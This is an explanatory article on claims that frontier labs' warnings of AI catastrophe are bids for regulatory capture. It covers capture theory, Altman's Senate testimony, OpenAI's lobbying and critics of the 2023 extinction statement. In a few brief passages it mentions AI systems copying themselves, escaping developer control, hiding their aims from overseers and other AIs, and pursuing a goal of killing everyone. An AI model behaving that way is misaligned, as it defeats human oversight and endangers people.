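# Claims that AI catastrophic-risk warnings are a bid for regulatory capture

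## What regulatory capture is and what the accusation claims

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is written or enforced to serve the regulated industry's interest rather than the public's. Since 2023, critics have claimed that people who warn of catastrophes from artificial intelligence, including human extinction, are seeking regulatory capture. Many of these warnings come from the heads of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others come from groups that depend on donors in effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to where its members calculate they do the most good, including reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The critics say that the companies and donors talk about catastrophe to win rules that favour them, typically rules that a rich lab can afford to follow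 and a start-up cannot.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that technology firms that call for regulation also shape it, and so "convert public fears into private moats". But Dickinson's main example is a 2018 California privacy law, and Dickinson adds that nobody need have acted in bad faith while the legislature wrote it. In the political version of the accusation, by contrast, executives invent dangers they do not believe in. Both versions are called "capture", which is one reason to define the term first.

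### Acquired regulation

The modern theory begins with the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971. The common view then was that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler's thesis was that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, and that the regulation then works mainly for the industry's benefit. (The phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out.)

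Stigler began by asking why American oil producers and refiners had obtained quotas on imported petroleum instead of a cash subsidy. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and a subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been just as attractive to the industry. His answer was that existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new firm that came into refining. He concluded that an established industry wants control over who may enter more than it wants anything else from the state. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines, had not allowed one new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

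Stigler thought that regulation could favour small firms over large ones, because politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest could import 3.8 per cent. He also showed how the details of a rule can show who benefits from it. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and to 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, but the railways lost business only to trucks that ran between stations.

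Later writers have qualified the theory. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and cites the sentence about acquired regulation as the main example. Economists have also used "capture" in both a broad and a narrow sense. *Regulatory Capture*, by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2006), as quoted by Dickinson, defines the broad sense as any process through which special interests affect state intervention, and the narrow sense as the process through which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The accusation against AI companies mostly depends on the broad sense, because it concerns laws that legislators had yet to write. But that sense is so broad that it covers almost all lobbying.

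### What an accuser has to show

Stigler proposed inferring the purpose of a regulation from its effects, by finding out who gains and concluding that the regulation was meant to benefit them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this is far too easy, because every regulation moves money from some people to others, so an investigator who looks for winners will always find them. Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, a review of their book, describes capture as "a rather undisciplined political idea". Carpenter and Moss propose a stricter definition, under which regulation is captured only if it moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

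Anyone who alleges capture must then do three things: give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry, and provide evidence that the industry sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, since a benefit can arise by coincidence, by mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough either. If neighbours heard a father and son arguing a few days before the father's murder, the police have a reason to interview the son, but the argument does not show that he was the killer.

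Carpenter and Moss give an example of weak evidence for capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular clamour for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would adopt the railroads' view as it got older. The letter proves only that one interested observer expected capture, though scholars quoted it for decades as proof of capture itself. A leaked e-mail in which an AI executive remarks on how useful regulation could be would be similarly weak evidence.

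Firms seldom write down their intentions, so this standard will miss some firms that are guilty. Carpenter and Moss accept that, but argue that overdiagnosis is the more common error. Their reply seems right for formal findings of capture. It is less helpful to a legislator who has to vote next week on partial evidence, and who can reasonably be suspicious of a bill well before the proof is complete.

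Regulatory capture can be strong or weak. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new regime. In weak capture, industry influence has made the rule worse, but the rule is still better than none. People who accuse AI companies of capture often conclude that there should be no regulation. That conclusion follows only from strong capture, and even then a better rule may be available.

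### Two kinds of capture, and opposite lobbying

Stigler described what later authors call entry-barrier capture, in which rules are so costly or exclusive that smaller rivals cannot compete. Carpenter calls the reverse corrosive capture, in which the industry gets officials to weaken rules or leave them unenforced.

The distinction matters for AI because the two kinds of capture lead to opposite predictions about lobbying. A lab that wants an entry barrier should ask for demanding duties, favour licences, and resist exemptions for small developers. A lab that wants corrosive capture should ask for voluntary commitments, narrow definitions and low penalties. It may also ask for federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Carpenter and Moss describe how two federal banking regulators used preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s to stop states from applying their own mortgage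 laws to national banks and federal savings institutions. Whether preemption is corrosive depends on what the federal rule requires, since it can be stricter than the state rules it replaces.

Corrosion is probably the better starting guess for an industry as a whole. Carpenter and Moss observe that weaker rules lower costs for every firm, whereas a barrier helps some and hurts others, so firms will find it easier to agree on weaker rules. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* also worried mainly about absent, weak or lopsided AI rules. Still, a handful of frontier labs could agree on a barrier more easily than a whole industry could.

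One law can also show both patterns. In Dickinson's account of the California privacy law, industry groups softened its most aggressive provisions, and the remaining compliance costs fell hardest on small companies.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The image that critics of AI warnings use most comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle. Yandle had gone to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and were occasionally afraid he would get rid of them.

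Yandle's explanation was a coalition of groups with different motives. Baptists lobby for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they profit from selling alcohol while legal sellers are closed. The Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason to pass the laws. Yandle later called this a "perhaps novel but crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

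R Street, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the same comparison in 2023. The comparison fits only partly. In Yandle's story the bootleggers and Baptists are different people, and the Baptists mean what they say. The head of a frontier lab who warns about AI while selling it plays both parts, and the theory doesn't settle whether belief or commercial interest explains the behaviour. The theory also applies to opponents of regulation, who include sincere believers in innovation or free speech as well as firms with money at stake. *Bootleggers & Baptists*, a 2018 working paper by another regulatory economist, found that the pattern is universal and that the winning moral argument changes from one administration to the next.

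### An invented example of compliance costs

The economic argument behind the entry-barrier accusation is that fixed costs burden small firms more than large ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law costs every AI developer $2 million a year in audits, paperwork and security staff, whatever the developer's size. A firm with $10 million in revenue would spend 20 per cent of it on compliance, while a firm with $10 billion would spend 0.02 per cent. As a share of revenue, the small firm's cost would be a thousand times higher, and could easily put it out of business.

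Now suppose the legislature exempts every developer with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Burden without the exemption | Burden with the exemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, the large firm comes out ahead if the loss of small rivals adds more than $2 million a year to its profit. That is only 0.02 per cent of its revenue, so a company can honestly complain about the cost of a law and still gain from it. With the exemption, the large firm pays its $2 million and gets no protection from the small firm, which now has a slight cost advantage. The large firm still has an edge over firms that have just crossed the exemption threshold, whose burden is 20 times heavier than its own. That edge could matter, but it is a much weaker barrier to competition.

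Real rules have effects of this kind. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman argues that a rule can hurt competition and still be worth having on balance.

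AI bills often use a compute threshold instead of a revenue threshold to decide what a rule covers. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), above which the rule applies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the frontier keeps moving. A fixed threshold that covers only the richest labs today will cover smaller firms later, and some of them may be unable to comply. A threshold that is harmless to competition at first can therefore become a barrier if nobody updates it.

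The arithmetic also leaves out requirements that some developers could not meet however much they spent. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. Its developer often cannot monitor what users do with it, as Ball notes, and cannot guarantee that they will leave its safeguards in place. A duty to monitor all use would cost a closed lab some money, but it would effectively ban many open-weight developers from releasing their models.

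### Four claims inside one accusation

The capture accusation combines four claims: the warner does not believe the warning (*insincerity*), the proposed rule would help the warner against rivals (*advantage*), that advantage is the reason for the warning (*intent*), and the rules actually adopted serve the warner over the public (*outcome*). Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

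The best evidence of whether a warning is sincere is what the person giving it says in private. If an executive predicts disaster to senators, jokes about it in company email would nearly prove insincerity. Messages giving friends the same warning, written years before there was a product to protect, would be equally strong evidence of sincerity. Sacrifices such as delaying a release, forgoing revenue or giving up shares on resigning are also good evidence of belief, though small ones are weaker evidence because a company may regard them as advertising. Warnings from people with nothing to gain, such as a retired researcher with no shares and no grant, are less direct evidence. They show that informed people can arrive at the belief without being paid to, which makes it less likely that the executive is pretending.

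Critics often point out that the labs keep building the technology they call dangerous. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because someone who thinks less careful rivals will build it anyway has a reason to continue. That reason is also very convenient for someone who wants to get rich, so the labs' conduct fits both explanations. Sincerity is also a matter of degree. People tend to adopt beliefs that benefit them financially, and an executive may honestly hold a belief that they would find less attractive if they were paid differently.

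Judging whether a rule would give a lab an advantage doesn't require knowing the lab's motives. It depends on the text of the rule and on who can comply with it and at what cost. Fixed costs, discretionary licences, and standards copied from one lab's existing practice support the accusation, while exemptions for small developers and duties that fall almost entirely on the lab giving the warning weaken it. Choosing what to compare the rule with is the hard part. A lab may lose money under a mild federal law compared with no law at all, and still gain compared with the dozens of state laws it was expecting.

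The most telling evidence of a lab's intent is how it responds when a bill changes. If legislators exempt small developers but leave large labs' duties as they were, a lab that backed the bill for the barrier to smaller competitors loses its reason to support it, while a lab that backed it for the safety duties has no new reason to withdraw. Internal documents that become public can also be evidence of intent, with the same caution that applies to Olney's letter.

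If a lab publicly calls for regulation and then privately lobbies to remove the binding parts of a bill, that is good evidence that it was not candid about wanting regulation. Critics tend to treat this as confirming the whole accusation, but it counts against the claim that the lab wants regulation as a barrier to entry, because a firm that wants such a barrier does not usually try to weaken it. The lobbying fits corrosive capture much better. The exception is a lab that opposes only the clauses that bind itself and leaves alone those that bind its rivals, so judging a case requires knowing which clauses the lab lobbied on.

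The outcome can be tested only once there is a rule or a decision not to have one. Even then, an industry-friendly result may have a cause other than capture. Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) modelled well-meaning regulators who make poor decisions to avoid criticism. She rejected the capture hypothesis and found that her model fitted the data on American state utility commissions and the electricity companies they regulate.

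Capture is even harder to judge by outcome in the case of AI, because whether a strict licensing rule serves the public depends largely on how dangerous the technology is. Keeping some firms out may be worth the loss of competition if the danger is real and severe, but if it is imaginary, the rule benefits only the firms already in the market. It is circular to argue that the rule is capture because the danger is fake, and that the danger is fake because the warning is a bid for capture, so the size of the danger has to be established independently of the accusation.

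A lab can believe its warning and stand to gain from the rule without acting for that gain. It can also believe the warning and pursue the advantage just as hard, which may be the most realistic case. Capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, requires intent and an outcome but not insincerity.

### Motive and truth

Even if an accuser proved that an executive was lying about their own beliefs for profit, the danger from AI would be just as large. Bootleggers profit from Sunday closing laws, but their profit has no bearing on whether drinking ruins families. A liar's claim can still be true, either by accident or because the truth happens to be the most useful thing to say.

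A motive is nonetheless a good reason to discount testimony, meaning a claim that the listener accepts on the speaker's word. How far to discount it depends on how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. In another invented case, a listener puts the chance of some danger at 10 per cent. A disinterested expert would warn of it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent if it were not. On hearing the expert's warning, the listener should move to 50 per cent (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09)). An executive who profits from alarm might warn 90 per cent of the time in either case. That warning carries no information, so the listener should stay at 10 per cent (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.81)).

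Discounting a warning because it is self-interested should at most return listeners to the estimate of the danger they had before they heard it. People often go further and treat the warning as evidence that there is no danger, which would make sense only if an executive were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was.

The discount also matters more when nobody else can check a lab's claims. Labs know things about their own models that outsiders do not, and Dickinson stresses how much legislators depend on regulated firms for technical knowledge. Because of this dependence, a warning could serve capture even if it never mentioned a rule. An article in ProMarket lists control over the information around policy as one of three ways special interests gain undue influence. Legislators can rely less on a lab's word if an independent evaluator, an outside body, tests its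 models or safety practices, provided the lab cannot choose what the evaluator sees or publishes.

It is not always obvious whether a company benefits from warning that its product might kill people. Such a warning gives customers, insurers and courts a reason to be wary, and listeners normally find statements more credible when they hurt the speaker. Critics answer that the warnings also advertise how powerful the product is. Both effects are plausible, and their relative size may depend on the audience, since an investor may take a warning as evidence of a powerful product while a regulator takes it as an admission of danger.

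A company's motives are a stronger reason to doubt the remedies it proposes than the dangers it warns about. "AI could cause a catastrophe" is a separate claim from "the government should therefore license AI developers." The company has far more room to serve itself when proposing a remedy, because several remedies might address the same danger and only some of them would hurt its rivals. A legislator can therefore take the company's warning seriously and still have someone else draft the bill.

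The labs' accusers can have interests at stake too. Investors in start-ups, developers of open-weight models and politicians who have promised deregulation all stand to gain if the public stops listening to the labs. Their claims about the labs' motives deserve the same skepticism as the labs' claims about AI, but the accusation, like the warnings, may still be true.

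## Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony and the licensing proposal

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to support a new agency that would license the most capable AI models. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also testified, as did Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who often criticises the AI industry. Critics of AI warnings have since treated Altman's request as a clear case of a company using fear to win protection from competitors.

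### What Altman proposed

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. Licensing is stricter than registration because it requires a company to get the government's permission rather than just tell it what the company is doing. Altman also wanted a broad range of experts to write and regularly update the safety standards, and governments to coordinate licensing across borders.

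Altman was more definite when he spoke. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman first proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He then proposed safety standards under which a model, before release, would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and escaping its developer's control. He also asked for audits by independent experts, in addition to checks by the company and the agency.

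Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licence for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, and not for the models of 2023. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest but that he would prefer to list capabilities, such as manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs, or helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers working below the line would come under a different framework.

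When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said it might slow American industry so much that China pulled ahead, and it might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He wanted the pressure to fall mainly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and called for "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors", the technology news site GeekWire reported. Altman therefore described the entry-barrier problem himself, before anyone at the hearing had mentioned capture. It is easy to praise small companies in testimony, but he was also giving senators a reason to write an exemption for them into a bill.

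### How the senators and other witnesses responded

The senators were friendly. Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever asking Congress to regulate them. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which require a licence to build, and liked the idea of an agency that could put a company out of business. Marcus agreed with Graham about the agency and also proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. Montgomery disagreed and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators, though she later accepted that a nimble monitoring agency might be needed.

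Several people at the hearing raised the danger of capture. Marcus warned Welch that rules could look like action while they "just keep out the little players". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that rules can help big companies get bigger, and that the companies would outmaneuver any agency without its own scientific expertise. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate. He preferred to let people who had been harmed sue AI companies. Lawsuits do not require newcomers to get permission before entering the market, but Marcus pointed out that they can take a decade.

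Marcus supported licensing even though he feared regulatory capture. He had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, which he had just accused of drifting from its mission and becoming dependent on Microsoft. People could therefore support licensing on its merits, so a lab's support for it is not by itself a sign of bad faith.

Altman's answers at the hearing also fit poorly with the claim that he was trying to frighten senators into protecting OpenAI. Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, Altman said only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

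### How a licence could keep rivals out

A company with enough money, chips and staff can train and sell a model and be held responsible for any harm afterwards, unless a licensing law requires it to get permission first. License applicants have to pay for tests, auditors, security and lawyers, and fixed costs like these burden small companies most.

A new company also has to wait for approval before it can sell anything. If a review takes six months and the company spends $20 million a month (both figures are invented), it needs $120 million to cover its spending during the review. An established lab has to wait for approval of its next model too, but it can keep selling its last one.

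The standards might favour the labs that already exist when the agency writes them. Few people outside the labs knew how to test for dangerous capabilities in 2023, so a new agency would probably have borrowed the labs' methods. Altman told Hawley that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, and that he wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had developed. If the agency had adopted them, OpenAI would already have done much of the work needed to comply, while a rival with different methods might have had to start again. Altman also offered to recommend people qualified to administer the new rules. The offer was reasonable because few people were qualified, but an agency staffed on the advice of a company it regulates is at obvious risk of capture.

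A cautious agency might also refuse to license powerful open-weight models at all. If it revokes a closed lab's licence, the lab can switch the model off, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Under a capability threshold, a start-up with a modest model never has to apply for a license, but a growing company faces these obstacles when it tries to match the leading labs. This still benefits those labs, because such companies are the competitors they have most reason to worry about. A company with a much weaker model was probably not taking many of their customers anyway.

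The wording of the threshold also matters. A developer can calculate how much computation it will use before it starts training, but it has to test a model to find out what the model can do, so companies near a capability threshold would pay for some testing even if they turned out to be exempt. Altman's biological example would probably have covered very few models. His other example, a model that can influence what people believe, might have covered many, including small ones. Marcus had told the same hearing about research in which language models changed their users' views. A licence with that threshold could have applied to the developers Altman said he wanted to spare.

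### The critics' case

About a year after the hearing, the free-market economics site Econlib published a full version of the accusation, written by a start-up founder who had worked on AI at Microsoft and a research intern at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argued that OpenAI could keep its profits high either by constantly improving ChatGPT, which is expensive, or by getting the government to reduce the number of competitors. The cost of chips and talent already made it hard to enter the market, and they thought regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible". They also found Altman's warnings suspiciously vague, because they believed someone with specific concerns would have stated them.

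The article is right that OpenAI had something to gain from a licence and that licences keep companies out of markets. But it infers Altman's motive from OpenAI's incentive, an inference Carpenter and Moss warn against. It also omits the licensing threshold and everything Altman said about small companies. The complaint about vagueness is partly right, since Altman was evasive with Blumenthal but gave Kennedy and Ossoff specific examples.

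Altman told Senator Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough to get health insurance. That weakens the claim that he wanted licensing in order to make himself rich, but he could still have had a commercial motive. OpenAI had investors to repay, and a chief executive can badly want to beat competitors without owning shares.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

A month after the hearing, TIME published documents that made Altman's call for regulation look much less straightforward. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on records the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. The records concerned the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which was then a draft. The draft placed strict requirements on "high risk" systems, including traceability and human oversight, and some lawmakers wanted to put general-purpose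 models in that category.

Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, an earlier language model, was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have covered systems whose output could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to review.

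The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment, and it gave the makers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties, so OpenAI's influence is hard to judge. OpenAI told TIME that European policymakers had asked for its views, and that the law had changed a good deal since then.

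Altman could defend both positions without contradicting himself. The lobbying in the documents dates mostly from 2022 and concerned models that he considered fairly weak, while his licensing proposal was for much stronger ones. But in May 2023, the month of the Senate hearing, he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon withdrew the remark. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

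The episode points towards corrosive capture, because OpenAI was trying to reduce its own obligations. It did this even though new developers would have found strict duties on general-purpose models harder to meet than OpenAI would.

### From licensing to federal preemption

By 2025 OpenAI was asking for nearly the opposite of a licensing requirement. In March, in its suggestions to the White House for the Trump administration's AI action plan, it asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. Companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government would get relief from these binding laws. OpenAI said state rules could burden American companies and so help China.

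Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing on how the United States could stay ahead of China. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted that he repeatedly rejected specific calls for regulation. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to require government approval of AI models in advance, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He did not think the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set AI standards, though he said it could be helpful. He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

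Altman's answer to Cruz made no exception for the most capable models, although in 2023 he had asked for tests that a model must pass before release, which is a form of advance approval. Altman might say that he had never proposed the kind of "heavy-handed" European system Cruz had asked about. He did not oppose all regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether the industry could regulate itself, he said no, and he told another senator that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process.

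However, Altman barely mentioned safety in his later testimony. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, contrasted this with the dozens of references to it in 2023. The hearing's subject partly explains the change, but by the summer of 2024 OpenAI had also lost about half of the employees who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI.

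OpenAI kept to its new position. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported in June that Altman would oppose mandatory approval while asking Congress to pay for more government testing. Without mandatory approval, the government may learn from testing that a model is dangerous but lack the power to stop its release. In September, Altman told Axios that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's model Astra in a voluntary process (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). No licensing law followed his 2023 proposal.

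### Why OpenAI's position changed

One explanation is that OpenAI attempted regulatory capture and then gave up. In 2023 it had the best-known AI product in the world, and a licence might have protected its lead. By 2025 Altman was telling senators that Google also had some of the best models and that China was not far behind. An American licence would have slowed OpenAI down without stopping Chinese labs from developing better models. This explanation is coherent, but it doesn't fit well with the earlier record. OpenAI was already resisting strict rules in Brussels in 2022, and at the 2023 hearing Altman volunteered exemptions that would have made the licence a weaker barrier to competitors.

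Altman says he changed his mind. He told Schatz he had become more afraid of regulation going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works", and gave the example that OpenAI often had to launch products later in the European Union because of the EU's lengthy procedures. People change their minds for reasons like this, but the change was also very convenient, since OpenAI now had more than 500 million weekly users and a new administration opposed strict AI rules. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood.

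Altman may also have proposed licensing because he did not expect Congress to adopt it. On the day of the hearing, O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules. The request made OpenAI look responsible and committed it to very little. This would explain why OpenAI proposed strict rules in Washington, where they were a distant prospect, while resisting them in Brussels, where lawmakers were about to vote. OpenAI's opposition in 2024 to SB 1047, a California safety bill, fits the same pattern. But no public evidence shows what Altman expected, and he could not have been sure that Congress would not act. Graham and Welch both wanted an agency, and he had dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before the hearing.

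This last explanation fits the whole record best, but it doesn't imply that Altman was lying. He may well have wanted a licence for some future system, found it easy to say so while nobody was drafting the rules, and liked the idea less as the burdens became clearer. The capture explanation is the weakest of the three, mainly because OpenAI so often lobbied for fewer obligations.

### Verdict on the four claims

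The charge that Altman was insincere about the danger is unproven and probably false. The sentence Blumenthal quoted comes from Altman's blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, when he had no AI lab to protect. Marcus, sitting beside him, told the senators that Altman's sincerity was obvious in person. This is weak evidence, because people are poor at judging honesty from someone's manner, but it counts for a little more coming from a critic. There is better reason to doubt how firmly Altman believed in licensing, because he called something very similar disastrous two years later.

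The evidence partly supports the claim of *advantage*. Altman's proposed licence would have applied first to OpenAI and Google, and not to most small developers. It could still have protected those two companies from competitors trying to reach the frontier, especially open-weight developers. How much protection it gave would have depended on details that were never written into law.

OpenAI had a motive to keep competitors out, but no public document shows that Altman proposed the licence for that reason. The exemptions he suggested are evidence against that intent. His later opposition to advance approval is also evidence against a lasting plan to exclude competitors, though he could have had such a plan briefly.

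The licensing proposal does not meet the *outcome* test for capture, because no such law exists. Critics have a better case with the EU's AI Act, because European lawmakers made changes that OpenAI wanted. Those changes reduced the duties on makers of general-purpose models, so if they amounted to capture, it was corrosive capture, the kind that weakens regulation.

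## The 2023 extinction statement and its open-source critics

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence warning that he and hundreds of others had signed. The *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

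The statement proposes no law, licence or agency, so readers cannot judge from its text alone whether it would have helped OpenAI against rivals. Critics who called it a bid for regulatory capture had to read it together with the rules that some signatories were requesting elsewhere, such as Altman's licensing proposal.

### Who signed

The list gives each person's employer at the time, and the signatories had very different stakes.

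| Group | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Executives of frontier labs | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario and Daniela Amodei (Anthropic) |
| Staff of frontier labs | Jan Leike (OpenAI), Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Evan Hubinger (Anthropic) |
| Academics who also worked for a lab | Samuel Bowman (New York University and Anthropic), Elad Hazan (Princeton and Google DeepMind) |
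| Academics who listed no lab | Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto, emeritus), Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Andrew Barto (Massachusetts, emeritus), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| Developers of open models | Emad Mostaque (Stability AI), Curtis Huebner (EleutherAI) |

Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei ran the labs that a strict licensing requirement was most likely to protect, so the accusation of regulatory capture fits their signatures well. Their employees had a similar financial interest, though usually a smaller one.

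It is much harder to argue that the academics who signed were protecting a lab. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, and Hinton had just left Google. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Russell and Barto had each co-written the standard textbook in their field. Signatories who were professors in Beijing would have gained nothing from an American licence.

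Some signatories would have lost money or influence under rules against open models. Stability AI had become known for letting anyone download its image generator, and EleutherAI is a research group that publishes its models. At least two Meta employees also signed, although none of Meta's leaders did.

Signing was easy because the one-sentence statement committed nobody to anything. Staff of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, also signed, and people who depend on such funders have their own stake. The list of signatories is good evidence that many well-informed people without an AI lab of their own shared the worry in 2023, but it provides little evidence of what Altman privately believed.

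### Andreessen, Ng and LeCun

A week later Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the best-known version of the accusation in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He cast sincere believers in the danger as Yandle's Baptists, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source competition.

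Andreessen expected the bootleggers to win. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks then grew much larger. The law may not have caused that growth, but Peltzman's point about small banks leaving the market gives the comparison some support.

Andreessen then extended the charge to people at universities, think tanks and activist groups, writing that anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By that rule, almost anyone paid to study the dangers of AI would count as one. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of its links and found researchers already employed by Stanford who had studied AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

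Andreessen accepted that attacking people's motives was not enough, so he argued against the fear itself. He said AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it isn't alive and cannot want to kill anyone. He also complained that believers in the danger offer no falsifiable hypothesis. That complaint has some force, but his point about life doesn't address the usual worry that a system pursuing a goal could do enormous harm without being alive or hating anybody.

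Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and teaches at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", and so were creating fear of human extinction. According to Business Insider, Ng thought lobbyists were using this fear to push for laws that would badly damage the open-source community.

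Ng was more careful in writing. That autumn Senator Chuck Schumer held a series of forums to educate senators about AI. Ng conceded in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that some people who spread such fears were sincere. But he thought large companies could use the fear to "pull up the ladder" behind them, non-profits could raise money to fight imaginary dangers, and individuals could gain visibility and speaking fees. These incentives exist, but Ng gave no evidence of how far they explain the warnings.

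Ng's better argument was about the danger itself. He sketched one way that AI might wipe out humanity within 100 years and put a number on each step:

- a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves killing everyone (0.1 per cent)
- other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it (1 per cent)
- the rogue system gains the means to do it (1 per cent)

Multiplying these gives one chance in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. If each step is ten times as likely, the result is one in 10,000. The steps may also be linked, since a system that can hide its aims from its developer might hide them from other AI systems too. The calculation also covers only one of several possible routes to extinction. Still, Ng showed his reasoning, so readers can find the step they disagree with.

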